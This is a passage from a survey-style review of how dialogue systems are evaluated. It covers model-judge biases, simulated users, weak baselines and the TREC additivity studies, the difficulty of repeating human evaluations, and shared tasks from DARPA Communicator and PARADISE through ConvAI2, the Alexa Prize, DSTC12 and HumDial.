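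Model judges may also rate agents more generously than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to fill in the same questionnaire as their human participants. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by more than half the width of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Scoring without a model judge has problems too. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. But they couldn't see the database, so some may have been satisfied with an agent that had made the wrong change.

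Two experiments from 2023 measured the effects of answer order and length on model judges. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. By changing which answer came first, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists by repeating the items in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 only 9%. Newer judges may be much harder to fool, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows how much the result depends on the judge. Researchers can reduce the effect of order by asking twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same.

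Judges can also confuse one quality with another. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu et al., 2024) defines 11 qualities of a text and 18 ways of damaging it, each aimed at particular qualities. A good judge would lower its scores only for the damaged qualities, but the models tested often lowered scores for unrelated ones too. If a judge does this in a dialogue study, a paper that reports gains in fluency, relevance and empathy may have measured one improvement three times.

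### When a hosted model disappears

Companies regularly withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the original τ-bench paper had used, but it had been unavailable since October 2025. Old scores remain a valid record, but nobody can add a new system to the same table.

Suppose a model judge gives system A 72 points, and the company that provides it then withdraws it. A new judge gives system B 70. B looks worse, but the new judge might give A only 66 for the same conversations. If A's conversations were saved, someone can easily check this by having the new judge score them.

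Saved conversations don't help when the withdrawn model played the user, because testing B requires new conversations with that model. The researchers have to run A again with a new simulated user, which is impossible if A itself relied on a withdrawn model. They can avoid most of these problems by using a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can keep a copy. Gemma-31B, one such model, followed its instructions in 85% of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, nearly as often as the best hosted model, and cost less than a third as much.

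### Mem0 and Zep on LoCoMo

In 2025, Mem0 and Zep published very different scores for the same product on LoCoMo, a test made up of long conversations and questions about them. A model judge marked the answers as right or wrong. Both companies sell software that helps AI assistants remember earlier conversations, so both had a commercial interest in the result.

| Source of the score | Zep's score on LoCoMo |
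|---|---|
| Mem0's paper, April 2025 | 66% |
| Zep's first reply | 84% |
| Mem0's answer to that reply | 58% |
| Zep's corrected figure | 75% |

Mem0's paper reported a score of 67% for its product, or 68% for a version that stores facts as a graph. Zep objected that Mem0 had set up Zep's product wrongly, for example by treating both speakers as one user and putting dates in the message text instead of the date field. Mem0 objected that Zep had changed the prompt and had counted correct answers to a group of trick questions but left those questions out of the total. Zep then lowered its own score by nine points.

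Zep scores ten points below Mem0's best version or seven above it, depending on which figure one accepts. Both figures Zep published for its own product are higher than both of Mem0's figures for it, as the companies' interests would predict. Someone with no product to sell would need to rerun both systems, after each company had checked the setup of its own software. Mem0's paper also included a baseline that gave the model the entire conversation and scored 73%, more than either product in that paper. This baseline is slower and costs more per question, but its score suggests that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to show much need for a memory system.

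### What two papers would have to share

There are still good reasons to use simulated users and model judges. Researchers can test every system on the same 500 simulated customers, as *CompanionBench* did, repeat the test after each change, and see how a system recovers from its own mistakes. Human testing on that scale would be too expensive for most teams.

Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same version of the same tasks and simulate the user with the same model, prompt, personas, temperature, turn limit and stopping rule. If a model judges the result, the judge, its scoring prompt and its view of the conversation must also be the same. Papers need to report a model's settings as well as its name. Sonnet-4-6, for example, played Jain and Sandhu's customers without its extended reasoning because their software didn't pass on the setting. Readers could not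 have guessed this from the table, but Jain and Sandhu reported it, along with the exact version of the τ²-bench code and their two changes to it.

Publishing the full conversations would also let other researchers look for impossible tasks and talkative customers.

Matching settings make two scores comparable, but they don't show that either agent works well for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That is sensible, but a small set will catch only large errors. With 50 human conversations per agent and a success rate around 60%, each agent's margin of error is about 14 points either way, which is larger than many of the gaps that papers report.

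## What incomparable results do to cumulative progress

Research accumulates when later teams can build on earlier work without redoing it. To do that, they need to rank results from different papers so they can start from the best existing system. They also need to see which change caused each gain so they know which ideas to keep.

### Why gains do not chain

Suppose one paper reports that system A scored 66% on its test and a baseline scored 60%. Another reports that system C scored 94% on a different test, on which the same baseline scored 90%. Which system looks like the bigger advance depends on how the gain is measured. A gained six points and C only four, but C removed a larger share of the baseline's errors. It cut the failure rate from 10% to 6%, a 40% reduction, while A cut it from 40% to 34%, a 15% reduction.

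Neither figure ranks A against C, because nobody has run both on one test. A reader who wants to guess the missing scores has to assume that something about each gain would carry over to the other test:

| Assumption | C on A's test, where A scored 66 | A on C's test, where C scored 94 |
|---|---|---|
| The gain in points carries over | 64 | 96 |
| The share of errors removed carries over | 76 | 91.5 |

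A wins on both tests under one assumption, and C wins on both under the other. Both assumptions could also be wrong. C may have fixed a kind of mistake that hardly occurs in A's test, and would then gain almost nothing there.

Gains from separate papers don't add up reliably either. Say one paper adds idea X to a baseline, another adds idea Y to the same baseline, and both use the same test. The gain from using X and Y together is

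$$\Delta_{XY} = \Delta_X + \Delta_Y + I$$

where Δ stands for a gain over the baseline and *I* is the interaction, the amount by which the ideas help or hinder each other. If X adds 6 points, Y adds 20, and the two together also add only 20, then *I* is −6 and X is useless to anyone who already has Y. Neither paper measured *I*, so the reader can't know this.

A shared baseline can link two papers if both teams ran the same version of it on the same test set, with the same measure and protocol. If the baseline scores 60.2 in one paper and 59.9 in the other, the setups probably match, and the reader can compare A and C directly, allowing for noise. If it scores 60 and 67, the setups differ somehow, and the BlenderBot comparisons showed why subtracting seven points from C's score may not correct for the difference.

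When the test sets differ, one shared baseline isn't enough to establish how the two scales relate. Testing several older systems on both sets would help. If they kept the same order and similar gaps, there would be some basis for guessing how A and C compare. A baseline score copied from an earlier paper doesn't help, because it contains no information about the new paper's setup.

### Weak baselines

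Even a correctly measured gain means little if the baseline was poor. Copying an old score is the easiest way to get a baseline, but the rescoring of 13 MultiWOZ systems showed how much such scores can change. Rerunning the old system is better, though a team may spend far more time tuning its own system. Patlan and colleagues add that researchers have less reason to tune old baselines when everyone evaluates differently.

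New systems are often larger than the ones they replace. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had crowdworkers choose between replies from two versions of Blender, and the version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the one with 90 million. Researchers who tested a new training method on the large model, with the small one as a baseline, could credit the method with a win that came entirely from size.

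*An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (Wen, Luo and Mou, 2022) found that 23% of the test samples in DailyDialog, and 34% of those in a common version of OpenSubtitles, also appear word for word in the training data. A model can score well on these samples by memorising them. The BLEU-2 score of T5-small, a small language model, fell from about 34 on the original DailyDialog test set to about 8 after identical and near-identical samples were removed.

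They then cleaned both datasets and retrained two recent systems, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, whose developers had published them as advances using the overlapping data. For comparison they trained a plain Transformer, the standard design of the time, and two models that had already learned from large amounts of general text (T5-small and GPT-2). These are the BLEU-2 scores:

| System | DailyDialog, one previous turn | DailyDialog, several turns | OpenSubtitles, one previous turn | OpenSubtitles, several turns |
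|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 7.33 | 7.35 | 4.89 | 4.64 |
| AdaLabel | 6.72 | 6.13 | 5.66 | 5.75 |
| DialogBERT | 5.42 | 6.34 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| T5-small, pretrained | 8.74 | 9.49 | 6.76 | 7.38 |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 7.67 | 8.55 | 7.02 | 7.26 |

AdaLabel beats the plain Transformer on OpenSubtitles but loses to it on DailyDialog, and DialogBERT loses to it on every dataset. Both pretrained models beat AdaLabel and DialogBERT in every comparison. A reader of the original papers would have worked on these specialized designs instead of pretraining.

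The table is weaker evidence against AdaLabel and DialogBERT than it looks. BLEU with a single reference is a poor measure of reply quality. AdaLabel's replies were more varied than the plain Transformer's in most settings, which may have been one of its aims. DialogBERT was a smaller model and picked its words partly at random, which tends to lower overlap with a reference. Wen and colleagues ran the released code for both systems directly on the new data, so they may have suffered from the same lack of tuning that weakens other people's baselines.

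Researchers can go for years without comparing strong systems directly. Blender and DialoGPT were two of the leading public chatbots of 2020, and as far as Lee and colleagues knew, nobody had compared them before. Their study tested ten systems on five sets of prompts and paid crowdworkers about $1,300 in total, so cost is not a good reason to skip such comparisons. However, the study didn't settle how the systems ranked. On one set of 200 prompts, Blender beat more opponents than any other system, but two statistical ranking methods placed it only fourth and fifth. The results also have the weaknesses of judging single replies.

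*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) compared several chatbots side by side using the same method, and found that a system that picked its replies from a stock of existing ones beat every system that wrote its own. The paper called this surprising because researchers had been concentrating on systems that write. If they had had a common comparison earlier, they might have put some of that effort elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how common weak baselines are. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorts the limitations that researchers admit to in language-technology papers. It puts 957 papers, about 6%, in a category for flawed evaluation, which covers inconsistent setups and a lack of comparable baselines, but also unrelated problems such as too little diversity among annotators. A separate category with 181 papers, about 1%, includes failures to reproduce a rival system because its code was abandoned or its description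 incomplete. But researchers can only admit to weak baselines they have noticed, and they have little incentive to look for them.

### Ten years of search-engine research

The best measurement of the effect of weak baselines comes from research on search engines, a field that already had the shared test data dialogue researchers keep asking for. Since the 1990s, an annual evaluation called TREC has produced test collections, each made up of documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Anyone can score a new search method on an old collection and compare the result with the original entries.

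In the 2009 workshop paper *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues checked whether scores on TREC collections had risen. They went through every paper from one leading conference between 1998 and 2008, and from another between 2004 and 2008, and found 108 that reported ordinary search results on these collections. They recorded each paper's baseline score and improved score, mostly in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

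Many papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but scores on TREC's 1998 collection show no upward trend over the decade. Scores on the other collections for ordinary search follow much the same pattern. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best original automatic entry. Terrier, a search engine that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, which was better than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

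Weak baselines are most of the explanation. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), the fuller account of the same survey, reports that baselines often scored below the median original TREC entry. Suppose a team raises a search engine's score from 0.18 to 0.21. The gain can be real and significant but useless to anyone who could have downloaded a system that scores 0.248. A field can publish such papers for ten years, all of them correct, without making progress.

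Results did improve over the years on one task, a web search task from 2003, so the method could detect progress. The survey also found that the 108 papers drew on 11 basic collections, but researchers took subsets and combined them, producing 83 different collections.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, later found a fault in how people read these results. A TREC query comes with a short title and longer descriptions. The best original entries had commonly used all the text, while many later papers used only the title, which is harder. Published results beat the best original title-only entry more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them did. A famous demonstration that gains don't add up had therefore mixed two setups in one graph. Its finding about weak baselines still holds, but the claim that search didn't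 improve at all for a decade is too strong. Lin (2018) was still quoting that claim as "damning" two years after the correction.

Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether a gain over a weak system predicts a gain over a strong one, which is the interaction *I* from earlier. In one experiment, they took 71 search systems entered in TREC between 2009 and 2011 and applied six published techniques for making results cover several meanings of a query. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor predictor of a gain on a strong one, and some strong systems got worse. Testing a technique on several weak systems reduced the chance that it would seriously harm a strong system, but did not raise the chance that it would improve one.

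This is a precedent for dialogue, not evidence about it. If anything, dialogue researchers are in a worse position. Armstrong and colleagues could draw their graphs because they had hundreds of scores on the same collections, but the published scores of open-domain chatbots have too little in common to be graphed this way.

### Trying to repeat old human evaluations

A team that wants to add its system to an old table of human ratings has to repeat the old experiment. In 2022 a large group of laboratories planned to repeat such experiments from across language technology, each in more than one laboratory. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the plan failed.

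They searched a leading conference and its sister journal for papers since 2018 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants".

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Contained a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| The author answered an email | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| At least one experiment had all its details | 15 |

Most of the 61 papers excluded at the start had no new human evaluation of a system, so the fair starting point is 116 papers. Of those, 15 (13%) remained at the end. Dialogue was the second most common topic among the 116, after summarisation, but only one of the 20 fully described experiments was about dialogue.

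Many of the 116 papers left out basic details. In 59, it was unclear how many people took part in the study, and in 37, it was unclear what kind of people they were. Sometimes even the authors could no longer say which outputs the raters had seen, usually because a graduate student had run the study and left without keeping the files. Some authors at companies couldn't share the material for business reasons.

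Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat, but five had flaws or errors serious enough to make repetition questionable. They now correct and standardise an old study, run the new version twice, and compare the two results, instead of repeating the original exactly. This is a sensible way to study reliability, but it no longer tests whether the original scores can be reproduced.

Relying on authors' replies might have led to an underestimate of how many experiments are repeatable, since people who ignore emails may still have their files. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, therefore also checked 20 papers drawn at random from a larger set, using only public information. They found both the raters' interface and the rated outputs for one of the 20. They estimated that about 5% of experiments could be repeated, or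 about 20% with the authors' help.

The same paper collects results from the experiments that people managed to repeat, on tasks such as translation and text simplification. No repeat experiment reproduced the original order of systems on all its criteria. The order stayed the same on only three of 13 criteria and reversed completely on three others, though each of those reversals probably involved only two systems. Scores were most consistent when raters had a simple two-way choice, with a coefficient of variation of 6%, compared with 72% in the worst case.

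*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) counts several hundred pairs of original and repeated scores from five years of shared tasks on reproduction, nearly all from human evaluations. Another 513 pairs, mostly from automatic metrics, come from papers in which researchers reran an older system, typically to get a fairer comparison than the published scores would allow. The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop (2026) now invite teams to test how strong the baselines in recent papers were, including by comparing them with random guessing.

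### Progress without a common test

Dialogue systems have clearly improved, even though their published results often can't be compared fairly. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) wrote that early systems struggled to produce fluent and relevant replies, while the best systems at the time of writing mostly did not. Current assistants are far better still. Anyone who talked to a chatbot in 2019 and to one built on a recent language model could tell them apart within a minute, without a test set.

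A large enough gap between two systems' scores also shows which is better, even when their setups differ. On MultiWOZ, LAVA's rescored Success rate was over 30 points above the published rate of the best 2018 baseline. The rescoring moved no system's Success rate by more than 18 points, so LAVA is almost certainly better. Many comparisons within papers were also sound, and a researcher who built on the winner each time would usually have made progress.

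Even without a common test, researchers can tell whether the field has advanced, but incomparable scores hide the small and medium differences that most individual papers report.

We can know that today's systems are better without knowing why. A current assistant is much larger than a chatbot from 2019, was trained on far more text, and went through several kinds of training that the older one lacked. Comparing the two measures only the combined effect of these changes, which can be large even if half of them contributed nothing.

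Some ideas have good evidence even without comparable results. Pretraining on general text raised BLEU in all four columns of Wen and colleagues' table, Smith and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the chatbot with extra training on dialogue, and larger models have continued to do better in many laboratories. Agreement among groups with different datasets and metrics is a slow substitute for a shared test, but it probably works well for ideas with big effects. It does not settle whether a method worth two or three points helps. Researchers may have dropped a real improvement because a rival paper had an easier test set, or may still be copying a useless component because its first paper had a weak baseline.

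Knowledge about dialogue can also get lost between research communities. *An Analysis of the Recent Visibility of the SigDial Conference* (2021) argues that as the wider field took up chatbots, it neglected decades of findings by dialogue specialists and rediscovered some of them. The specialists have an interest in making this claim, but the overlap in DailyDialog supports it. A member of Wen's team had already reported the overlap with other researchers in 2019 and 2020, yet leading conferences were still publishing new systems tested on the uncleaned data in 2021.

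## Shared tasks, from telephone travel systems to DSTC12

In a shared task, organisers test many teams' systems in the same way, so nobody has to copy a rival's score from an earlier paper or rebuild the rival's system. The organisers release training data for teams to build their systems on. After a deadline, they use one script to score all the entries on a test set that the teams haven't seen, then publish an overview of the results. The test set, measure and protocol are the same for everybody, so a gap between two entries comes from the systems or from chance.

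A shared task can take just a few months. DSTC12, the 2025 dialogue competition, had a training period from January to April, tests in April and results in May (*The Twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12)*, 2025).

A hidden test set gives less protection if teams can submit as often as they like, because a team that tries a hundred versions will probably find one that scores well by luck. DSTC12's evaluation track therefore allowed five attempts. ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for chatbots, allowed one submission a month and required teams to hand over their source code so the organisers could run the tests themselves.

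### Nine travel systems on the telephone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Communicator to develop systems that could plan a trip by phone. In 2000, recruited callers each phoned nine competing systems, planning seven assigned trips and two of their own choosing. The organisers varied the order in which callers met the systems, as Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders (2002) explain in *2000 Communicator Evaluation*, so no system always came first. The assigned trips weren't quite identical, though, because the organisers substituted new cities each day. The documentation at the Linguistic Data Consortium describes the replacements only as "allegedly similar".

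The 2001 evaluation had a different design, which Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, compare with the first:

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 9 | 8 |
| Duration | 9 days | 6 months |
| Systems per caller | All of them | One |
| Form of the assigned trips | Written table | Recorded speech |
| Conversations | 662 | 1,242 |

The organisers switched to recorded speech because callers in 2000 had read the table aloud, which produced unnatural phrases such as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". They gave each caller a single system so that people could get used to it, as real customers would.

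The reported improvements from 2000 to 2001 in task completion, satisfaction and speech recognition were large. Some of the rise in completion may have come from the new evaluation design. The 2001 callers were all frequent travellers who used the same system repeatedly. They got a bonus for completing an itinerary, and the completion score relied partly on their own reports. The gain in speech recognition is more convincing, because the 2001 conditions were harder. Callers could use any kind of phone, some weren't native speakers, and more of the systems let callers interrupt.

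The comparison within 2001 was sounder, but it didn't produce a simple ranking. After each call, people rated five statements from 1 to 5, giving a total satisfaction score from 5 to 25. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues' companion paper, *DARPA Communicator*, identifies the systems by number. No system scored significantly higher on satisfaction than system 6, but most of the others did not differ significantly from it.

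How the systems compared on task completion depended on the definition of success. System 5 left callers with nothing booked in 11% of calls, the lowest rate, and system 2 did so in 14%. But system 2 completed the whole trip, including any car and hotel, in 50% of calls. Systems 5 and 6 never did, because their developers had no realistic database of cars and hotels. This probably hurt their satisfaction scores less than it might have, since only 210 of the 694 real trips needed a car or hotel.

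### PARADISE

The organisers analysed both evaluations with PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) had designed to compare systems with different strengths. In their example, one train timetable system asks callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while another builds the confirmation into its next question. The first system completes more tasks, but its conversations are about twice as long. PARADISE uses the satisfaction of actual users to set how much task completion and conversation length each count.

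Its measure of task success starts with a list of the facts that the caller and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train. After the conversations, the researchers compare the facts that got through with the correct ones. They measure the match with kappa (κ), the same kind of chance-corrected statistic that Finch and Choi used for agreement between raters. The formula for performance is

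$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i), \qquad \mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The costs *cᵢ* can include the number of turns or corrections. The function 𝒩 expresses each quantity as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and corrections are on the same scale. Researchers fit the weights *α* and *wᵢ* by regression so that the combination of success and costs best predicts users' satisfaction ratings. They can then estimate satisfaction for new conversations without a survey.

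Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78, and the number of turns drops out. The quicker system scores 0.44 because callers had to correct it less, while the system with greater task success scores −0.44. The difference isn't quite statistically significant.

PARADISE was meant to allow comparisons between different tasks because κ corrects for guessing. Suppose one system has to identify which of two trains a caller wants, another has to identify one of 20 equally popular cities, and both are right 75% of the time. The first gets a κ of 0.50 and the second 0.74, because the city is harder to guess. But with hundreds of possible cities, chance agreement is almost zero, so κ is nearly the same as the plain success rate. κ also doesn't correct for other kinds of difficulty, such as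 a noisy line or cities with similar names.

The full performance score is even harder to compare across papers. Because 𝒩 expresses every value relative to the average of the study's own data, the average performance in every study is zero. A system that scores 0.44 among weak systems may therefore be worse than one that scores −0.44 among strong systems. Walker and colleagues warned against applying one study's weights to other systems or tasks.

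The two Communicator evaluations support that warning, even though they involved the same task and many of the same laboratories. These are the four factors that both analyses share:

| Factor | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Time taken | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Speech recognition errors | −0.21 | −0.17 |

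The 2000 analysis used recognition accuracy, so its sign is reversed here. A system that is one standard deviation above average on completion, one standard deviation slower than average, and average on everything else would score 0.28 with the 2000 weights and −0.12 with the 2001 weights. The formulas explained only 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001, compared with 92% in the invented example.

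### The Dialog State Tracking Challenge

The next long-running series started with a narrower problem, dialogue state tracking. A dialogue state tracker is the part of a task-oriented system that keeps the record of what the user wants. If a speech recogniser mishears a bus route and the caller corrects it, the tracker should change its estimate. Williams, Raux and colleagues (2013), in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, wrote that the lack of a common testbed and measures was hampering progress on this task. Their challenge supplied 15,000 human-computer conversations in a standard format and a set of evaluation measures.

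In the Spoken Dialogue Challenge, an earlier competition that Deriu and colleagues describe, the organisers sent evening calls about Pittsburgh bus timetables to competing systems and asked the callers for feedback.

Tracking suited a shared test because a tracker doesn't affect what the caller says next. Every team could therefore run its program on the same recorded calls, which isn't possible when whole systems hold conversations. But a better tracker doesn't necessarily lead to more successful calls. The first round attracted 27 entries from nine research groups. On two of the four test sets, fewer than half of the entries beat simple baselines.

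The second round, in 2014, moved to restaurants, and the third, the same year, to tourist information. In the third, trackers had to handle kinds of request that weren't in their training data. The fourth, in 2015, used conversations between people. According to DSTC's website, the organisers renamed the series Dialog System Technology Challenges after the fifth round because researchers wanted to work on a wider variety of problems. Later rounds had several competitions, called tracks, which the organisers selected by peer review. The eleventh had five tracks. The organisers planned three to five for the twelfth, according to DSTC's *Call for Proposals*, but selected two.

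The widening kept the series relevant but made it less useful for measuring progress over time. A team could compare its tracker with the others in the same round, but the next round might have a different domain or task. Researchers also stopped using a common protocol once a round was over. For example, systems in different papers on the DSTC-8 data chose from different numbers of candidate replies.

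### ConvAI2: the winner on metrics and the winner with people

ConvAI2 gave each chatbot a short description of a person to play, such as someone who likes skiing and hates Mexican food, and had it get to know a stranger. The training data came from conversations between crowdworkers who did the same. The original test set was already public, so the organisers collected a new one with 1,015 conversations and 100 new characters. They scored 23 entries on perplexity, Hits@1 and F1 and invited the top seven to a second round with people, but one team declined.

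In the second round, paid crowdworkers chatted with each system for four to six turns and rated how much they had enjoyed it from 1 to 4. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* gives these results:

| Team | Place on automatic metrics | Perplexity (lower is better) | Hits@1 | F1 | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
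| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Organisers' baseline | – | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |

Hugging Face led by a wide margin on all three automatic metrics, but human raters scored Lost in Conversation higher. ADAPT Centre came second on the metrics and last with human raters. The rank correlation between the metric and human rankings of the six teams is −0.31. With six teams this could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that the metrics can rank good chatbots. Human raters scored the organisers' baseline above three of the six finalists and level with a fourth, so the first round may have removed some of the better systems. Real people, rated in the same way, scored 3.48.

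F1 was an especially poor guide. The organisers found that a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, slightly more than Hugging Face. To find out why people preferred Lost in Conversation, two organisers reread a sample of both teams' conversations without knowing which system was which, and both agreed with the crowdworkers. A common complaint was that the Hugging Face chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it started a reply with a word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. None of the three metrics counts questions over a conversation.

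The human test also missed repetition. Only 86% of Lost in Conversation's replies were unique across its conversations, compared with 97% of Hugging Face's. A regular user might tire of this, but a crowdworker who talks to the chatbot once for a few minutes won't notice it.

The organisers also let volunteers talk to the chatbots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, which was closer to real use. They discarded the volunteers' ratings because many conversations were senseless, were offensive or ignored the instructions, and they had no systematic way to filter these out. One volunteer who had mostly typed "Bye" gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a sensible conversation about dogs got a 4.

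The competition's code was probably at least as useful to later researchers as its ranking. The perplexity formula in the organisers' report is missing the minus sign and the exponential, so anyone who followed it would get a negative number instead of 16.3. The mistake did little harm because the scoring code was public.

### The Alexa Prize: ratings from real users

Amazon had already run a competition with real users, the $2.5 million Alexa Prize of 2017, in which 16 university teams built chatbots for general conversation. People who asked their Alexa device for a chat got one of the chatbots at random, without knowing which team had built it. At the end, they gave one to five stars for how they felt about speaking with it again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports that users had over a million conversations.

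The average rating rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals, and the three finalists' average rose from 2.77 to 3.35. The chatbots almost certainly improved, since teams could read users' feedback and ratings throughout. But people who try a new feature in its first week may differ from those who use it months later. Running an unchanged chatbot for the whole period would have separated the two effects.

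Public ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars on a scale that spans only four. With that much variation, a chatbot needs about 860 ratings before its average is accurate to within a tenth of a star. The margin with 30 ratings is about half a star. Few other organisations could collect the hundreds of thousands of ratings that Amazon had.

The average rating also depended on who the raters were. It was 3.0 among all users, 2.8 among people who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice, and 2.4 among a group recruited to judge how engaging the chatbots were. The recruited group's ratings correlated at 0.93 with the users' ratings across chatbots, so the ranking was similar and the difference mattered little within the competition. But a later paper that used one of these averages for comparison could be wrong by more than half a star.

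Amazon's team combined ten measures into one score for each chatbot, giving it a point for every measure on which it came within the margin of error of the best two. The combined score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings. Two of the ten measures correlated more strongly with ratings on their own, at 0.81 for the typical length of a conversation and −0.88 for the share of incoherent replies.

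Three judges, rather than the users, decided the 2017 Alexa Prize final. The conversations and systems remained private, so outsiders couldn't rescore them. The ConvAI2 organisers, who ran a rival competition, complained about this secrecy and thought the prize had done little for basic research. When Finch and Choi reread 100 Alexa Prize conversations, their expert's ratings barely agreed with the users'.

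### DSTC12's evaluation track

The task in one DSTC12 track was to build automatic metrics that score whole conversations. The test set, from late 2024, had 120 conversations between students and six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mistral. Each conversation lasted about 15 turns on an assigned topic, such as finding an apartment or handing in homework late. Afterwards the student answered questions about ten qualities of the chatbot. The organisers compared these answers with the metrics' scores.

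Two teams entered this task. The organisers' baseline was simply a prompt asking Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, to score all ten qualities from 1 to 5. It beat both teams. These are the rank correlations with the students' ratings in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*:

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
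| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Official average, ignoring minus signs** | **0.168** | **0.150** | **0.136** |
| **Average with minus signs** | **0.122** | **0.060** | **0.090** |

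The official average treats a correlation of −0.22 the same as one of 0.22. The organisers ignored the signs because a team might have scored a quality on a reversed scale. But a reversed scale can't explain the results for skill, where even the organisers' baseline had a negative correlation although its prompt asked for competence. If the signs are kept, the baseline still ranks first, but Team 2 overtakes Team 1.

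Ignoring the signs also gives a useless metric a score above zero. With 120 conversations, random scores would produce correlations of about 0.07 in absolute value, so the baseline's 0.168 is only about 0.1 better than chance. Only ten of the 30 correlations reach the roughly 0.18 needed to pass the usual significance test at that sample size, although the organisers write that most were statistically significant.

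All the metrics favoured Mistral, but the students ranked it significantly lower. The organisers called this strange and thought it probably explained why the correlations were much lower on the test set than on the development data, which had no conversations with that version of Mistral. Anyone who used one of these metrics to choose a chatbot could have picked one that the students liked less. However, the test set had only 120 conversations, about 20 per chatbot, and all of them came from six students.

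The track didn't test the best available judges, because teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers wanted efficient methods that didn't depend on prompting the largest models.

The track's other task, detecting unsafe replies, also attracted two teams. The winner never sent the organisers an official description of its system, so other researchers can learn little about why it worked.

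### HumDial and the wait for DSTC13

HumDial, a two-track challenge for spoken dialogue systems at a 2026 speech conference, drew more interest. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 100 teams registered and 15 made valid submissions. Professional actors performed scripts written by language models.

The first track tested whether systems could follow a speaker's emotions and reply with empathy. Half of each final score came from a model judge, Qwen3-Omni-30B, and half from 20 human raters, who judged how appropriate the emotion was and how natural the voice sounded. The top three teams scored 4.27, 4.24 and 4.21 out of 5. On the human ratings alone, the third-placed team would have won, averaging 3.81 against the official winner's 3.79, and the runner-up would have fallen to fourth. These gaps are so small that the top teams were effectively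 tied, and the model judge's scores decided the winner.

The second track tested full-duplex conversation. Speed depends on hardware, so the organisers ran every system in the same software environment on the same type of graphics card. The final score was

$$\text{Score} = 0.4\,S_{\text{interruption}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{rejection}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{delay}}$$

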